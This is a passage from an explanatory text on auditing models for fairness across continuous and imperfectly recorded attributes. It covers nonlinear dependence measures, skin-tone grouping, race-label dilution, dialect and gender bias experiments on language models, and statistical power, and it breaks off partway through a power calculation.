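In the promotion example, the groups below and above 40 have the same average approval rate because the rate rises with age and then falls. If the rate only rose, the averages would differ at any cut-point. Everyone below the cut-point would have a rate no higher than the rate at the cut-point, and everyone above it would have a rate at least as high, so the two averages could be equal only if the rate were the same at every age. The same reasoning applies to a rate that only falls.

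A cut-point still weakens the relationship. Let A be an attribute with a standard normal distribution, and suppose a model's output is

output = r × A + noise

where the noise is unrelated to A and the output has a variance of 1. The linear correlation between A and the output is then r. Now split people at the median, and let B be +1 for those above it and −1 for those below. The correlation between B and the output is the average of B × output. The noise averages out, which leaves r times the average of B × A. Because B has the same sign as A, B × A is the absolute value of A, so

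correlation after the split = r × average of |A| = r × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × r

When an analyst splits the attribute at the median, a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.24. The share of variance that the attribute explains is the square of the correlation, so it falls by 36%. The analyst then needs about 1.6 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting the relationship.

The multiplier falls from 0.80 for an even split to 0.58 if only 10% of people are above the cut-point. With four groups of equal size, it is 0.93. An analyst with good reason to expect a steady rise or fall can therefore learn a fair amount from a few bands, but cannot use them to confirm that the expectation was right.

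### Measures that leave the attribute uncut

An analyst can avoid cut-points by using the conditional mean curve, which gives the average output at each value of the attribute. If the curve is flat, the average output does not vary with the attribute. Two of the four measures below summarise how far the curve is from flat, and the other two quantify the association between the attribute and the output.

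**The variance of the curve** is the variance, across the people in the data, of the average output given A. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) calls it DPVar. It is zero exactly when the curve is flat. The law of total variance splits it into a part between groups and a part within groups, so no choice of cut-points can make the variance between groups larger than DPVar.

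Generalized demographic parity, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the **average absolute deviation of the curve**. It takes the distance between the curve and the overall average at each person's value of the attribute, then averages those distances across people. It is in the same units as the output, which makes it easier to interpret than a variance.

**Maximal correlation.** The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, or HGR, allows the analyst to transform both variables before correlating them:

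HGR = the largest possible correlation between f(A) and g(output), over all functions f and g

The maximal correlation between two variables ranges from 0 to 1. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that it is zero only if the variables are independent, so it can detect any kind of dependence.

**Rank-based parity.** Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, propose a measure for rankings, such as lists of job candidates. Take every pair of people and check whether the one with the higher attribute value also has the higher position number. Kendall's correlation τ is the number of pairs for which this is true minus the number for which it is false, divided by the number of pairs. Their measure, Continuous Pairwise Parity, is

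CPP = 1 − |τ|

so a value of 1 means perfect parity.

A simple test shows how much the results of these measures can differ. Let A have a standard normal distribution and let the output be A². The output then depends only on the attribute, and is high for people at both extremes and low for people in the middle. The table also gives the values for the promotion example, assuming that the approval rate is constant within each age band.

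| Measure | Output = A² | Promotion example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after a split in the middle | 0 | 0 |
| Linear correlation | 0 | −0.04 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 0 | −0.025 |
| CPP | 1 | 0.975 |
| Average absolute deviation | 0.97 | 0.15 (15 points) |
| Variance of the curve | 2 | 0.025 |
| HGR | 1 | 0.32 |

(For the promotion example, the linear correlation uses the numbers 1 to 4 for the bands, and the rank correlation counts pairs with the same result as neither true nor false.)

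The measures in the first four rows detect none of the dependence on A. The linear correlation is zero because it is proportional to the average of A × A² = A³, whose positive and negative values cancel. The rank correlation is zero because changing the sign of every A reverses the order of the attribute but leaves the outputs unchanged, so pairs with the same order in A and in the output must be as common as pairs with opposite orders. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) give the same warning about linear and rank correlations in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, using the square of a uniform variable as their example.

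The measures in the last three rows all detect the dependence. The output here equals its conditional mean given A, so the variance of the curve is the variance of A², which is 3 − 1 = 2. HGR is 1 because f(A) = A² matches the output exactly.

CPP therefore tests for an overall trend. Ferrara and colleagues report values of 0.56 for a data set on crime in US communities, 0.72 for COMPAS, 0.85 for law students and 0.98 for German credit applicants. The value for German credit applicants rules out a strong overall trend, but a ranking that put the middle of the range first and both extremes last could score just as well. Ferrara and colleagues also raised CPP with their algorithm, which swaps neighbours in a ranking. On the three data sets with lower initial values, two measures that can detect curved relationships also improved.

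The same weakness can affect training. Petrulionyte and colleagues simulated data in which a feature's average depended nonlinearly on the attribute. Penalising a model for linear correlation with the attribute did not remove this dependence. On real data about 1,994 US communities, however, a linear penalty lowered the variance of the curve more than any other method did, but it also made the model much less accurate.

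HGR and the variance of the curve can also give very different results. If the output were 50 + A²/1000, HGR would still be 1, although the outputs would barely differ between people. HGR measures how closely two variables are related but not how large the differences in output are, so an analyst who uses it should also report the curve.

Conversely, the variance of the curve can be zero even when HGR is 1. Suppose each person's output is either A or −A, with equal probability. The average output is zero at every value of A, so the curve has zero variance. But people with extreme values of A get extreme outputs, and HGR is 1 because the output squared always equals A squared.

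Differences in spread matter when someone applies a cut-off to the scores. If scores are normally distributed with an average of 50 at every age, but the standard deviation is 10 for younger people and 20 for older people, a cut-off of 80 selects about 0.1% of the younger people and 6.7% of the older people. An analyst can detect this by applying the measure to the decisions instead of the scores. The average of a yes-or-no decision determines its whole distribution, so HGR is the standard deviation of the curve divided by that of the decisions. In the promotion example, that is √0.025 / √0.25 = 0.32.

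The choice of scale also matters for income. Replacing income with its logarithm changes a linear correlation, sometimes by a lot, because a few very high incomes no longer dominate it. The other measures in the table stay the same because they depend only on which people have the same income or on the order of incomes, and the logarithm preserves both.

### Continuous attributes and error rates

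The measures so far test whether outputs vary with the attribute, so they extend demographic parity. That may be the wrong standard if the true outcome also varies with the attribute. Grari and colleagues give the example of car insurance, where, if young drivers make more claims, an insurer that charged the same average price at every age would charge older drivers more than their claims cost. They suggest testing whether the model's errors, rather than its predictions, are independent of age.

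An analyst can also draw the curve for an error rate. In the hospital example, it would show, among patients who return within 30 days, the share whom the model misses at each age.

*FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) also extends equalized odds to continuous attributes. It estimates how well the true outcome predicts a person's attribute, first alone and then combined with the model's prediction. If adding the prediction doesn't help, the model satisfies equalized odds. A perfect model always does, because its predictions are the true outcomes. Demographic parity, by contrast, rules out a perfect model whenever the true outcome varies with the attribute.

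### What the measures cost to estimate

CPP is quick to compute and has no settings for the analyst to choose. A program can count the pairs by sorting the data, which takes time roughly proportional to n log n for n people.

The other measures require estimates of quantities that the data do not show directly, such as the average output at an exact age. If ages are recorded to the day, almost nobody shares an age with anyone else, so that average usually comes from one person. The analyst has to use data from people of similar ages and decide how similar they must be.

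To estimate the variance of the curve, Petrulionyte and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the model's output from the attribute. They fit it on one half of the data, evaluate it on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. The method works with several attributes at once, but they acknowledge that the estimate becomes difficult when there are many.

The existing estimator for generalized demographic parity uses kernel smoothing. At each point on a grid, it averages the outputs, giving more weight to people near that point. With 18 grid values per attribute, one attribute needs 18 points, but the ten demographic attributes in the data on US communities would need 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore had to compress the ten attributes into two, which kept about 64% of their variation.

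HGR is the hardest to estimate, because it involves a search over all possible functions. When both variables have only a few values, the answer is exact. The analyst builds a table whose entries are

P(a, y) / √(P(a) × P(y))

where P(a, y) is the share of people with attribute value a and output y, and HGR is the table's second-largest singular value (a standard quantity in linear algebra). For continuous variables, an unrestricted search is useless. If no two people have the same age, some function f matches every age to that person's output, so the correlation in the sample is 1 even for a perfectly fair model.

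Analysts therefore restrict the functions. Grari and colleagues train two neural networks to find f and g. An earlier method smooths the data with a kernel and computes an upper limit for HGR on a grid. Grari and colleagues object that the standard rule for choosing the kernel's width may not suit all data, and Lee and colleagues add that the method scales poorly with the number of attributes.

### Why smoothing is also a form of grouping

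Smoothing removes the sharp boundary between a 39-year-old and a 40-year-old, but it still averages out differences between ages that fall within the same smoothing window, much as an age band hides differences within the band.

Suppose ages are evenly spread, and the approval rate swings 10 points above and below its average in a regular wave that repeats every 20 years of age. A 20-year moving average always covers one full wave, so the estimated curve is flat. A 10-year window reduces the swings to 6.4 points, and a 5-year window reduces them to 9 points.

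Very narrow bands have the opposite problem, because chance alone can make their approval rates differ. Suppose a model approves 50% of people at every age, and an analyst sorts 1,000 people into 50 bands of 20. On average, chance produces a variance of about 0.012 between the bands' approval rates, which is half the true variance in the promotion example. With four bands of 250, it produces less than 0.001.

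A fixed band width may also suit only part of the range. A $20,000 band covers very different circumstances around $20,000, but nearly the same circumstances around $300,000. Bands with equal numbers of people vary in width to allow for this, but the top band may then group someone who earns $200,000 with someone who earns $2 million.

Flexible regressions and neural networks have no explicit width, but their settings determine how quickly the fitted curve can bend, which has the same effect. An analyst who reports a flat curve should therefore state how much smoothing was used and show the result for at least one setting with less smoothing. Repeating the calculation with randomly shuffled ages gives a benchmark, because any variance that remains is due to chance.

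### Skin tone

Skin tone, one dimension of race, is continuous, but most image data sets record it in categories. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) lists several schemes. CelebA, a data set of celebrity photographs, has two categories, "pale" and "not pale". Other data sets use the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, originally a classification of how skin reacts to the sun, or the ten shades of the Monk scale. People usually assign these labels from photographs, and their judgements can vary with their own culture and the race they perceive in the picture.

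The alternative is to measure colour. The CIELAB system describes a colour with three numbers: L* for lightness (from 0 for black to 100 for white), a* for the balance of green and red, and b* for the balance of blue and yellow. Equal distances between colours are meant to look equally large to the human eye. Dermatologists often combine two of the numbers into the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

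Lighter skin has a higher ITA. For example, skin with L* = 65 and b* = 18 has an ITA of about 40°, while skin with L* = 40 and the same b* has an ITA of about −29°. Researchers often divide ITA at fixed values into six groups that correspond to the Fitzpatrick scale. A second angle, hue, measures how reddish or yellowish skin is and can differ between people with the same ITA.

Measured colour contains error because the pixels in a photograph depend on the lighting. Shilova and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to estimate what a measuring instrument would record. They cannot publish its estimates, so other researchers cannot repeat the analysis exactly.

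**Choosing cut-points from the data.** Their method, FairGroups, chooses the cut-points that make the groups differ most:

1. Choose the number of groups.
2. Divide the range of the attribute into many small intervals.
3. For every stretch of neighbouring intervals, compute the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate.
4. For every possible set of cut-points, square the groups' differences from the overall rate and average them, counting each group in proportion to its size.
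5. Keep the set with the highest result.

The result in step 4 is the variance between groups. With a single cut-point it equals p(1 − p) × gap², where p is the share of people on one side, so the method tends to select cut-points that produce a large gap between groups of similar size. In the promotion example, it would select 50 as a single cut-point, and 30 and 50 as a pair. When Shilova and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 simulated people whose selection rate changed at four known points, it recovered the true groups almost perfectly.

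They then trained a model on 84,602 CelebA photographs of women to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive". They chose this task only as an illustration, because the labels are known to be biased. The darker a woman's skin, the less often the model gave her that label, and for the darkest skin tones it did so less often than the annotators had. The table compares two ways of dividing ITA into six groups. It includes results from applying the same model to FFHQ, a second data set of 26,906 photographs.

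| Grouping | Variance on CelebA | Variance on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick groups | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| FairGroups, with cut-points from CelebA | 0.092 | 0.090 |
| FairGroups, with cut-points from FFHQ | – | 0.093 |

The comparison on CelebA, 0.092 against 0.078, is weak evidence for the method. FairGroups searches for the grouping with the highest variance, so it was almost bound to beat any fixed grouping on the same data. The transfer to FFHQ is a fairer test. Cut-points from CelebA gave a variance of 0.090 there, well above the 0.079 for the Fitzpatrick groups and close to the 0.093 for cut-points chosen on FFHQ itself. The cut-points therefore reflect a pattern in how the model treats skin tone, not just chance features of one data set.

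Coarser groupings hid more of the disparity. Earlier work often split skin into light and dark at L* = 60. Shilova and colleagues found that both groups then had selection rates close to the overall rate, and they warn that this might be mistaken for evidence that the model does not discriminate. They also examined a standard grouping that uses lightness and hue to form four groups. One of the four had a selection rate close to the overall rate. When FairGroups redrew the boundaries, the group in the same part of the colour range had a rate about 20 percentage points below the overall rate. The two groups do not contain exactly the same people, so the standard boundary had mixed people whom the model rated low with others whom it did not.

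The reported variances seem too large. For the split at L* = 60, the paper gives a variance of 0.045, which would put at least one of the two groups 21 percentage points or more from the overall rate, yet it describes both groups as close to that rate. The figures would fit this description better if they were standard deviations. The groupings would rank in the same order either way.

Shilova and colleagues also tested whether better cut-points help to correct the model. They adjusted the scores in each group towards a common distribution, then used HGR to measure the remaining dependence between the predictions and the continuous ITA.

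| Correction | HGR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 79.3% |
| By Fitzpatrick group | 0.095 | 78.2% |
| By FairGroups group | 0.039 | 78.1% |

HGR here uses skin tone before it is divided into groups, so this test does not favour FairGroups as the variance does. Correcting by Fitzpatrick group removed only a quarter of the measured dependence, while correcting by FairGroups group removed more than two thirds, with almost the same loss of accuracy. The HGR values look too low, since a variance of 0.092 in a yes-or-no output would require an HGR above 0.6. But if the error affects all three rows alike, a model corrected to give equal results across the six Fitzpatrick groups can still depend on skin tone within them.

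## The recorded label and the concept it stands for

A finer grouping reveals more only if the recorded label captures what the model responds to. Suppose a model gives lower scores to people who write in a dialect. If every ethnic group in the data contains some people who write in it and some who do not, much of the difference in treatment will be within the groups, however many there are.

### What a race label combines

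"Race" can refer to several attributes of a person that often coincide but need not. Hanna and colleagues, adapting a list by Roth, distinguish the race a person identifies with, the box they tick on a form, the race other people take them to be, the race they believe others take them to be, and their physical appearance. Ancestry, dialect and neighbourhood are also associated with race. A model can respond to any of these only if its inputs reveal it, directly or indirectly.

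| Dimension | Usual record | Inputs that could reveal it to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | A box on a form | The form field |
| Race as others see it | The judgement of an interviewer, official or annotator | Records that contain such judgements |
| Skin tone and other features | A colour measurement or a rating | Photographs and video |
| Ancestry | Family history | Surname, place of birth |
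| Dialect | Samples of speech or writing | Messages, essays, voice recordings |
| Neighbourhood | An address | Postcode, location data |

A woman who ticks "Black" on a form might write in standard English and live in a mostly white neighbourhood. A chatbot that responds to dialect would treat her like most of its white users, and a lender that responds to postcodes would treat her like most of its white applicants. A hiring tool that responds to the box she ticked would treat her like other Black applicants.

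Hanna and colleagues recommend choosing the dimension of race that suits the outcome being studied. Self-identification suits a study of voting. The race that others perceive is usually more relevant to discrimination, because people who discriminate act on what they see or hear. Appearance at first glance suits a study of racial profiling in public places, while characteristics noticed through interaction, such as accent or surname, suit a study of discrimination at work or in housing.

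Even a well-chosen category can hide variation in another attribute. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) cites research showing that schools and the criminal justice system treat lighter-skinned Black people more favourably than darker-skinned Black people. Comparing averages for Black and white people cannot detect this difference in treatment.

They also describe how Facebook let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook did not ask users for their race, but inferred this affinity from the pages and posts they engaged with. The news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to exclude groups from seeing housing adverts. Facebook replied that affinity was not the same as race.

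Sometimes it is unclear which dimension a label records. The race labels in the COMPAS data came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the ProPublica journalists who first analysed the data how the office had assigned the labels, and he did not know. Police records may rely on self-identification, state records or an officer's observation, and a person's recorded race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

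### Gender and social class

Gender raises the same difficulty. A form may record legal sex or gender identity, while a model may receive only a first name, a pronoun, a photograph or a voice. These can indicate different genders for the same person, and a two-value label leaves out people who identify as neither.

Social class includes income, wealth, education, occupation and accent, among other things, and a comparison of income bands tests only income. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested education, in a study described in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026). They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies. All three models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. An audit that compared only users' incomes could have missed much of this effect.

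### How an imperfect label shrinks a gap

The loss from a poor label is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let T be 1 for people who truly belong to a group and 0 for everyone else, and let G be the recorded label. Suppose the model's treatment depends on T but, among people with the same T, does not depend on G. Let m₁ be the selection rate for true members and m₀ the rate for non-members.

People with G = 1 are a mixture. If a share p of them are true members, their selection rate is p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. If a share q of the people with G = 0 are true members, theirs is q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀. Subtracting the second from the first gives

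observed gap = (p − q) × (m₁ − m₀)

or, written out in full,

observed gap = true gap × [P(T = 1 given G = 1) − P(T = 1 given G = 0)]

Suppose a model selects 60% of true members and 40% of non-members, and that true members make up 70% of the people with G = 1 and 40% of those with G = 0. The model then selects 54% of the people with G = 1 and 48% of those with G = 0, so the gap between the labelled groups is only 6 percentage points, although the gap between true members and non-members is 20.

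*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) gives the multiplier as 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of people in each of the two labelled groups who do not belong there. In this example, the multiplier is 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3. For an error rate, the shares must be calculated only among the people the metric covers, such as patients who return to hospital.

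A label can be correct for most people and still hide most of the gap between members and non-members, especially when the group is small. Suppose 500 people in a population of 10,000 are members, and the label is correct for 90% of members and 90% of non-members. It marks 450 members and 950 non-members as group members, so only 32% of the people it marks are members, compared with 0.6% of everyone else. If labeling errors are unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between these shares, about 0.32. A true gap of 20 points therefore appears as about 6.

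Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) use this relationship in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* to train models on unreliable labels. The developer keeps the usual fairness constraint but tightens the tolerance. If the multiplier is 0.3, the observed gap must stay below 1.5 points to keep the true gap below 5. An auditor can estimate the true gap by dividing the observed gap by the multiplier, but the margin of error grows by the same factor. An observed gap of 6 points, give or take 3, becomes a true gap of 20, give or take 10, even if the multiplier is known exactly.

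T can be whichever dimension the model responds to, which need not be a person's "real" race. Suppose a hiring tool passes 60% of applicants who write in standard English and 40% of those who write in a dialect, whatever their race. If 35% of Black applicants and 5% of other applicants write in the dialect, the tool passes 53% of Black applicants and 59% of the others. The 20-point penalty for dialect appears as a 6-point race gap. An auditor who changed only the race field on each application would find no gap.

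### When the label is related to the outcome in other ways

The formula fails if people with the same T but different labels receive different treatment. The observed gap can then be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) examines what happens when a lender does not know applicants' race and an analyst infers it from where they live. Neighbourhoods where most residents belong to an advantaged racial group also tend to have higher incomes and credit scores, so the inferred label reflects wealth as well as race. In a hypothetical example, the analyst labels everyone in the richer neighbourhoods white and everyone in the poorer ones Black.

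| Approved | Richer neighbourhoods | Poorer neighbourhoods | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 420 of 700 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 600 of 1,100 (54.5%) |
| Black applicants | 165 of 300 (55%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 405 of 900 (45%) |
| Everyone | 585 of 1,000 (58.5%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 1,005 of 2,000 (50.3%) |

The true race gap is 9.5 points, but the analyst would report it as 16.5, which is the gap between the neighbourhoods. *Fairness Under Unawareness* shows that other relationships between neighbourhood, race and approval make the estimate too small instead.

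A developer can create an error in that direction by correcting a model with the recorded label. In the earlier example, the model selected 54% of people with G = 1 and 48% of people with G = 0. Suppose the developer raises the selection rate by 6 points for everyone with G = 0. An audit based on the label will then find no gap. But among people with the same label, the selection rate for true members is still 20 points higher than for non-members. If the two labelled groups are the same size, the overall gap between true members and non-members has only fallen from 20 points to about 18.

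The label may also depend on how people have been treated. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Saperstein and Penner suggesting that Americans who lose a job or go to prison become more likely to be classified as a darker race in later surveys, while those who rise in status become more likely to be classified as a lighter one. Benthall and Haynes note that critics attribute this pattern to measurement error. If the pattern is real, part of any racial gap in imprisonment exists because imprisonment changed how people were classified.

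### Dialect and explicit race labels

Several experiments have varied how a language model learns about someone's race. The best known is by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They tested 12 models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4. Each model read a tweet in African American English or standard American English, then estimated how likely various words were to describe the person who wrote it. The main set contained 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning that differed only in dialect.

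Hofmann and colleagues found that the models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", but made much more positive associations when asked explicitly about African Americans. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant on the basis of a single text. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another, they had to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death. They chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

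These percentages show that dialect alone changed the models' answers. They do not predict how the models would affect real trials, because no court would decide a case on such evidence. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors added, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, seems to have improved only the explicit associations. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. When the prompt named African Americans, the average rating of the associated words rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the only cue was dialect, the rating went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. An audit that used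 only prompts naming race would have shown a large improvement and missed that the associations with dialect had barely changed.

One possible reason is the reward models that developers use during training to predict which answers people will prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American English than for texts in the English typical of white Americans. They also often scored texts in African American English lower, and steered conversations towards the English typical of white Americans even when the user wrote in African American English.

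Newer models also respond to dialect, but an explicit label does not always make their ratings more favourable. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the difference grew when the prompt showed both versions side by side. Labelling the dialects in the prompt increased the difference further.

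Kondapally and colleagues describe the last result as contrary to earlier work. But Hofmann and colleagues used the name of a racial group as the label, while Kondapally and colleagues used the name of a dialect. Both results could be correct, because a model can learn to speak well of African Americans and still treat "African American English" as a sign of poor writing.

They also tried to remove the bias by training models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the difference on several traits when a model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. A developer who tested only single tweets could therefore have underestimated the problem.

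Haq and Saldías compared stated identity with dialect in two 2025 models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. In some prompts the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man, and in others the instruction was in African American English, Singlish or standard English. Stating an identity and writing in the associated dialect had different effects on how often the models declined to answer and on the tone of their answers. The comparison is imperfect because the stated identities came with an occupation and the dialect prompts did not. The dialect prompts were also artificial, since the researchers drafted them with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic guides.

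### Names, gender fields and pronouns

The result for gender can also depend on how a CV signals it. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 language models to choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each model then chose again with the names swapped, so the content of the CVs could not favour either gender. The experiment covered 70 occupations and produced about 30,700 decisions. Rozado also ran versions that changed how the CVs indicated gender.

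| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| First name only | Models chose the woman 56.9% of the time |
| First name and a field stating "male" or "female" | Models chose the woman 58.9% of the time |
| No gender signal ("Candidate A" and "Candidate B", assigned evenly) | Men and women did equally well |
| Pronouns after the name on one of the two CVs | Models chose the CV with pronouns 53.0% of the time |

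The gender field raised the gap between women and men from 13.8 points to 17.8. Ambiguous names can explain only a small part of this increase. A name that suits either gender dilutes the gap just as a wrong label does, but only five of the 220 first names, including Jordan and Taylor, were ambiguous. Even if the models had misread all five, the gap would have shrunk only from 17.8 points to about 17.0. The field therefore seems to have had an effect of its own, perhaps by drawing more attention to gender.

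"She/her" pronouns helped women and "he/him" pronouns helped men. If the pronouns had only made gender clearer, they should have helped women and hurt men, so they must have conveyed something besides gender. An analyst who treated them as just another indicator of gender would have mixed the effect of gender with the effect of whatever else they conveyed.

When the models scored CVs one at a time, the gender difference was negligible, at 0.09 standard deviations, and not statistically significant for any single model. As in the dialect experiment, side-by-side comparison revealed a difference that was mostly absent from separate ratings. Language models wrote all the CVs and job descriptions, so the effects may differ in size for real applicants.

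### Whether changing a label tests for discrimination

All these experiments change one signal and hold everything else fixed. US discrimination law often uses a similar test. In a 2020 case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court told courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." Critics argue that race and sex are not separate things that anyone can change in this way.

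*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops this objection using the Berkeley admissions figures, in which men and women tended to apply to different departments. A standard causal analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate variables, then tests whether a department would have treated the same applicant differently if the form had listed the other sex.

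This assumes modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one part of a system while the others stay as they are. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the link between men and mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. They draw a comparison with Catholicism, where beliefs and practices involving the Pope and the Mass are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of a Catholicism that exists separately from them.

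They also imagine a university that rejects applicants with attached earlobes. The policy would be irrational, but it would not raise the same concern as sex discrimination, because earlobes have no wider effect on how people live. Sex matters because society treats men and women differently in many connected ways. They argue that a test that removes those connections also removes the reason for testing.

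The objection matters for audits. Suppose an auditor changes the race field on a CV from Black to white but leaves the name Jamal and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. If the score stays the same, the auditor has learned that the model doesn't use the field, but the name and degree may still lower the score.

Many researchers respond that they measure the effect of perceiving someone's race, not of race itself. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the same problem arises for perceived race. Studies have found that names typical of Black Americans lead people to assume a lower income and a criminal record. A researcher who holds criminal record fixed must therefore decide whether such assumptions are part of perceiving race. If they are, holding them fixed removes part of the effect the researcher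 wants to measure.

They ask researchers who test for discrimination to state what they think race consists of and what fair treatment would be, because the choice of controls depends on both. They do not claim that such tests are impossible. Kohler-Hausmann, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, gives another reason to state what fair treatment would be. Calling an action discriminatory both describes it and judges it wrong, so a causal effect alone cannot establish that the action is discriminatory.

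*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends causal tests without treating race as a separate trait. Its example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, "because it is crimson" and "because it is red" are both correct explanations, at different levels of detail. Similarly, race can be a high-level attribute made up of lower-level ones, such as names, appearance and social position. Changing race then means changing some of those, and researchers must list which ones count.

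A high-level description is a good summary only if the lower-level changes it covers have similar effects. The bird pecks at both crimson and scarlet, so "red" is a good summary. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested responded positively to an explicit mention of African Americans and negatively to African American English. On this view, "the effect of race" on those models is a poor summary, because the effect is positive for one signal and negative for the other. An audit would do better to report the effect of each signal.

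Mossé and colleagues accept that their framework does not determine what belongs on the list. So in practice, the two sides ask an auditor to do much the same thing, which is to state and defend what counts as part of race. They still disagree about whether the result should be called a causal effect of race.

### Categories as products of hierarchy

Hanna and colleagues, like Benthall and Haynes, argue that governments created and revised racial categories while deciding who would have which rights, so the categories did not begin as neutral descriptions. US law once limited naturalisation to "free white" people. In 1922 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, ruling that he was not white even though he was Caucasian.

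If the categories are unequal statuses, the finding depends partly on which categories are chosen. A result of "no difference between Black and white defendants" in Broward County depends on how the sheriff's office classified people, as well as on how the model scored them. Hanna and colleagues add that most fairness criteria treat groups as interchangeable. Under these criteria, a 5-point gap counts the same whichever group it harms, although it may do more damage to people who already face disadvantages elsewhere.

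Benthall and Haynes conclude that a system will reproduce existing inequality if it ignores race, but will help entrench racial categories if it uses them. To avoid both problems, they propose inferring groups from patterns of segregation, using data on appearance, class and ancestry, and applying fairness corrections to those groups instead.

Hanna and colleagues object that although society created race, it still shapes people's lives, so replacing it with inferred groups fails to address the problem. Groups based on where people live may also be unsuitable for courts or workplaces. People would probably interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic ancestry tests often do with their results despite scientists' warnings.

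### The case for fixed categories

There are good reasons to keep official categories even if they measure the concept badly. Anti-discrimination law needs them because a court cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to each. Benthall and Haynes themselves note that the US government collects racial statistics partly to enforce civil rights law. Fixed categories also make it harder for a company to avoid blame by defining its own groups in a way that hides a gap.

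They also help track change. If an auditor uses different groups every year, nobody can tell whether the model or the grouping has changed. But keeping the wording the same is not enough. Until 1960, interviewers identified people's race for the US census, which then began asking people to identify their own. Hanna and colleagues note that this changed what the census measured, from appearance to something closer to cultural affiliation.

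The standard categories can also perform well. Howell and Emerson compared five ways of measuring race and found that a self-identified measure with five categories explained more of the inequality in income, housing and health than the alternatives did. This supports using such a measure to describe broad social inequality, but doesn't show that it can detect how a chatbot responds to dialect or how a camera responds to skin tone.

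An audit can therefore report results for the official categories and add a measure of whatever the model is likely to respond to. Benthall and Haynes recommend recording who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances. An auditor who collects the added measure for a random sample of the people in the data can estimate the two shares in the dilution formula. The auditor can also check whether the model treats people with the same value on that measure differently depending on their official label. If it does, the formula does not apply.

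## When the sample is too small to show a difference

An analysis can use a suitable label and fine groups and still find no gap because each group has too few people. More data will fix this problem, though not the problems caused by averaging or a poor label. Finer groups reveal differences that averages hide, but they make this problem worse because each contains fewer people.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no gap"

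Suppose a model selects 55 of 100 people in group A and 45 of 100 in group B. If the true selection rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. The usual cut-off for a significance test is 5%, so an analyst would report no significant difference.

However, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 percentage points in B's favour to 24 points in A's favour. The observed gap of 10 points is as far from 20 as from zero, so the data fit a true gap of 20 points about as well as they fit no gap.

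Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that significance tests cannot provide positive evidence of fairness. A test on a small sample can miss a serious violation. With a very large sample, almost any gap will be statistically significant, even one nobody would mind.

### The minimum detectable difference

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test on a given sample would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. For two groups of n people each, with selection rates near 50%, the calculation has four steps:

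1. The variance of each group's observed rate is 0.5 × 0.5 / n = 0.25/n.
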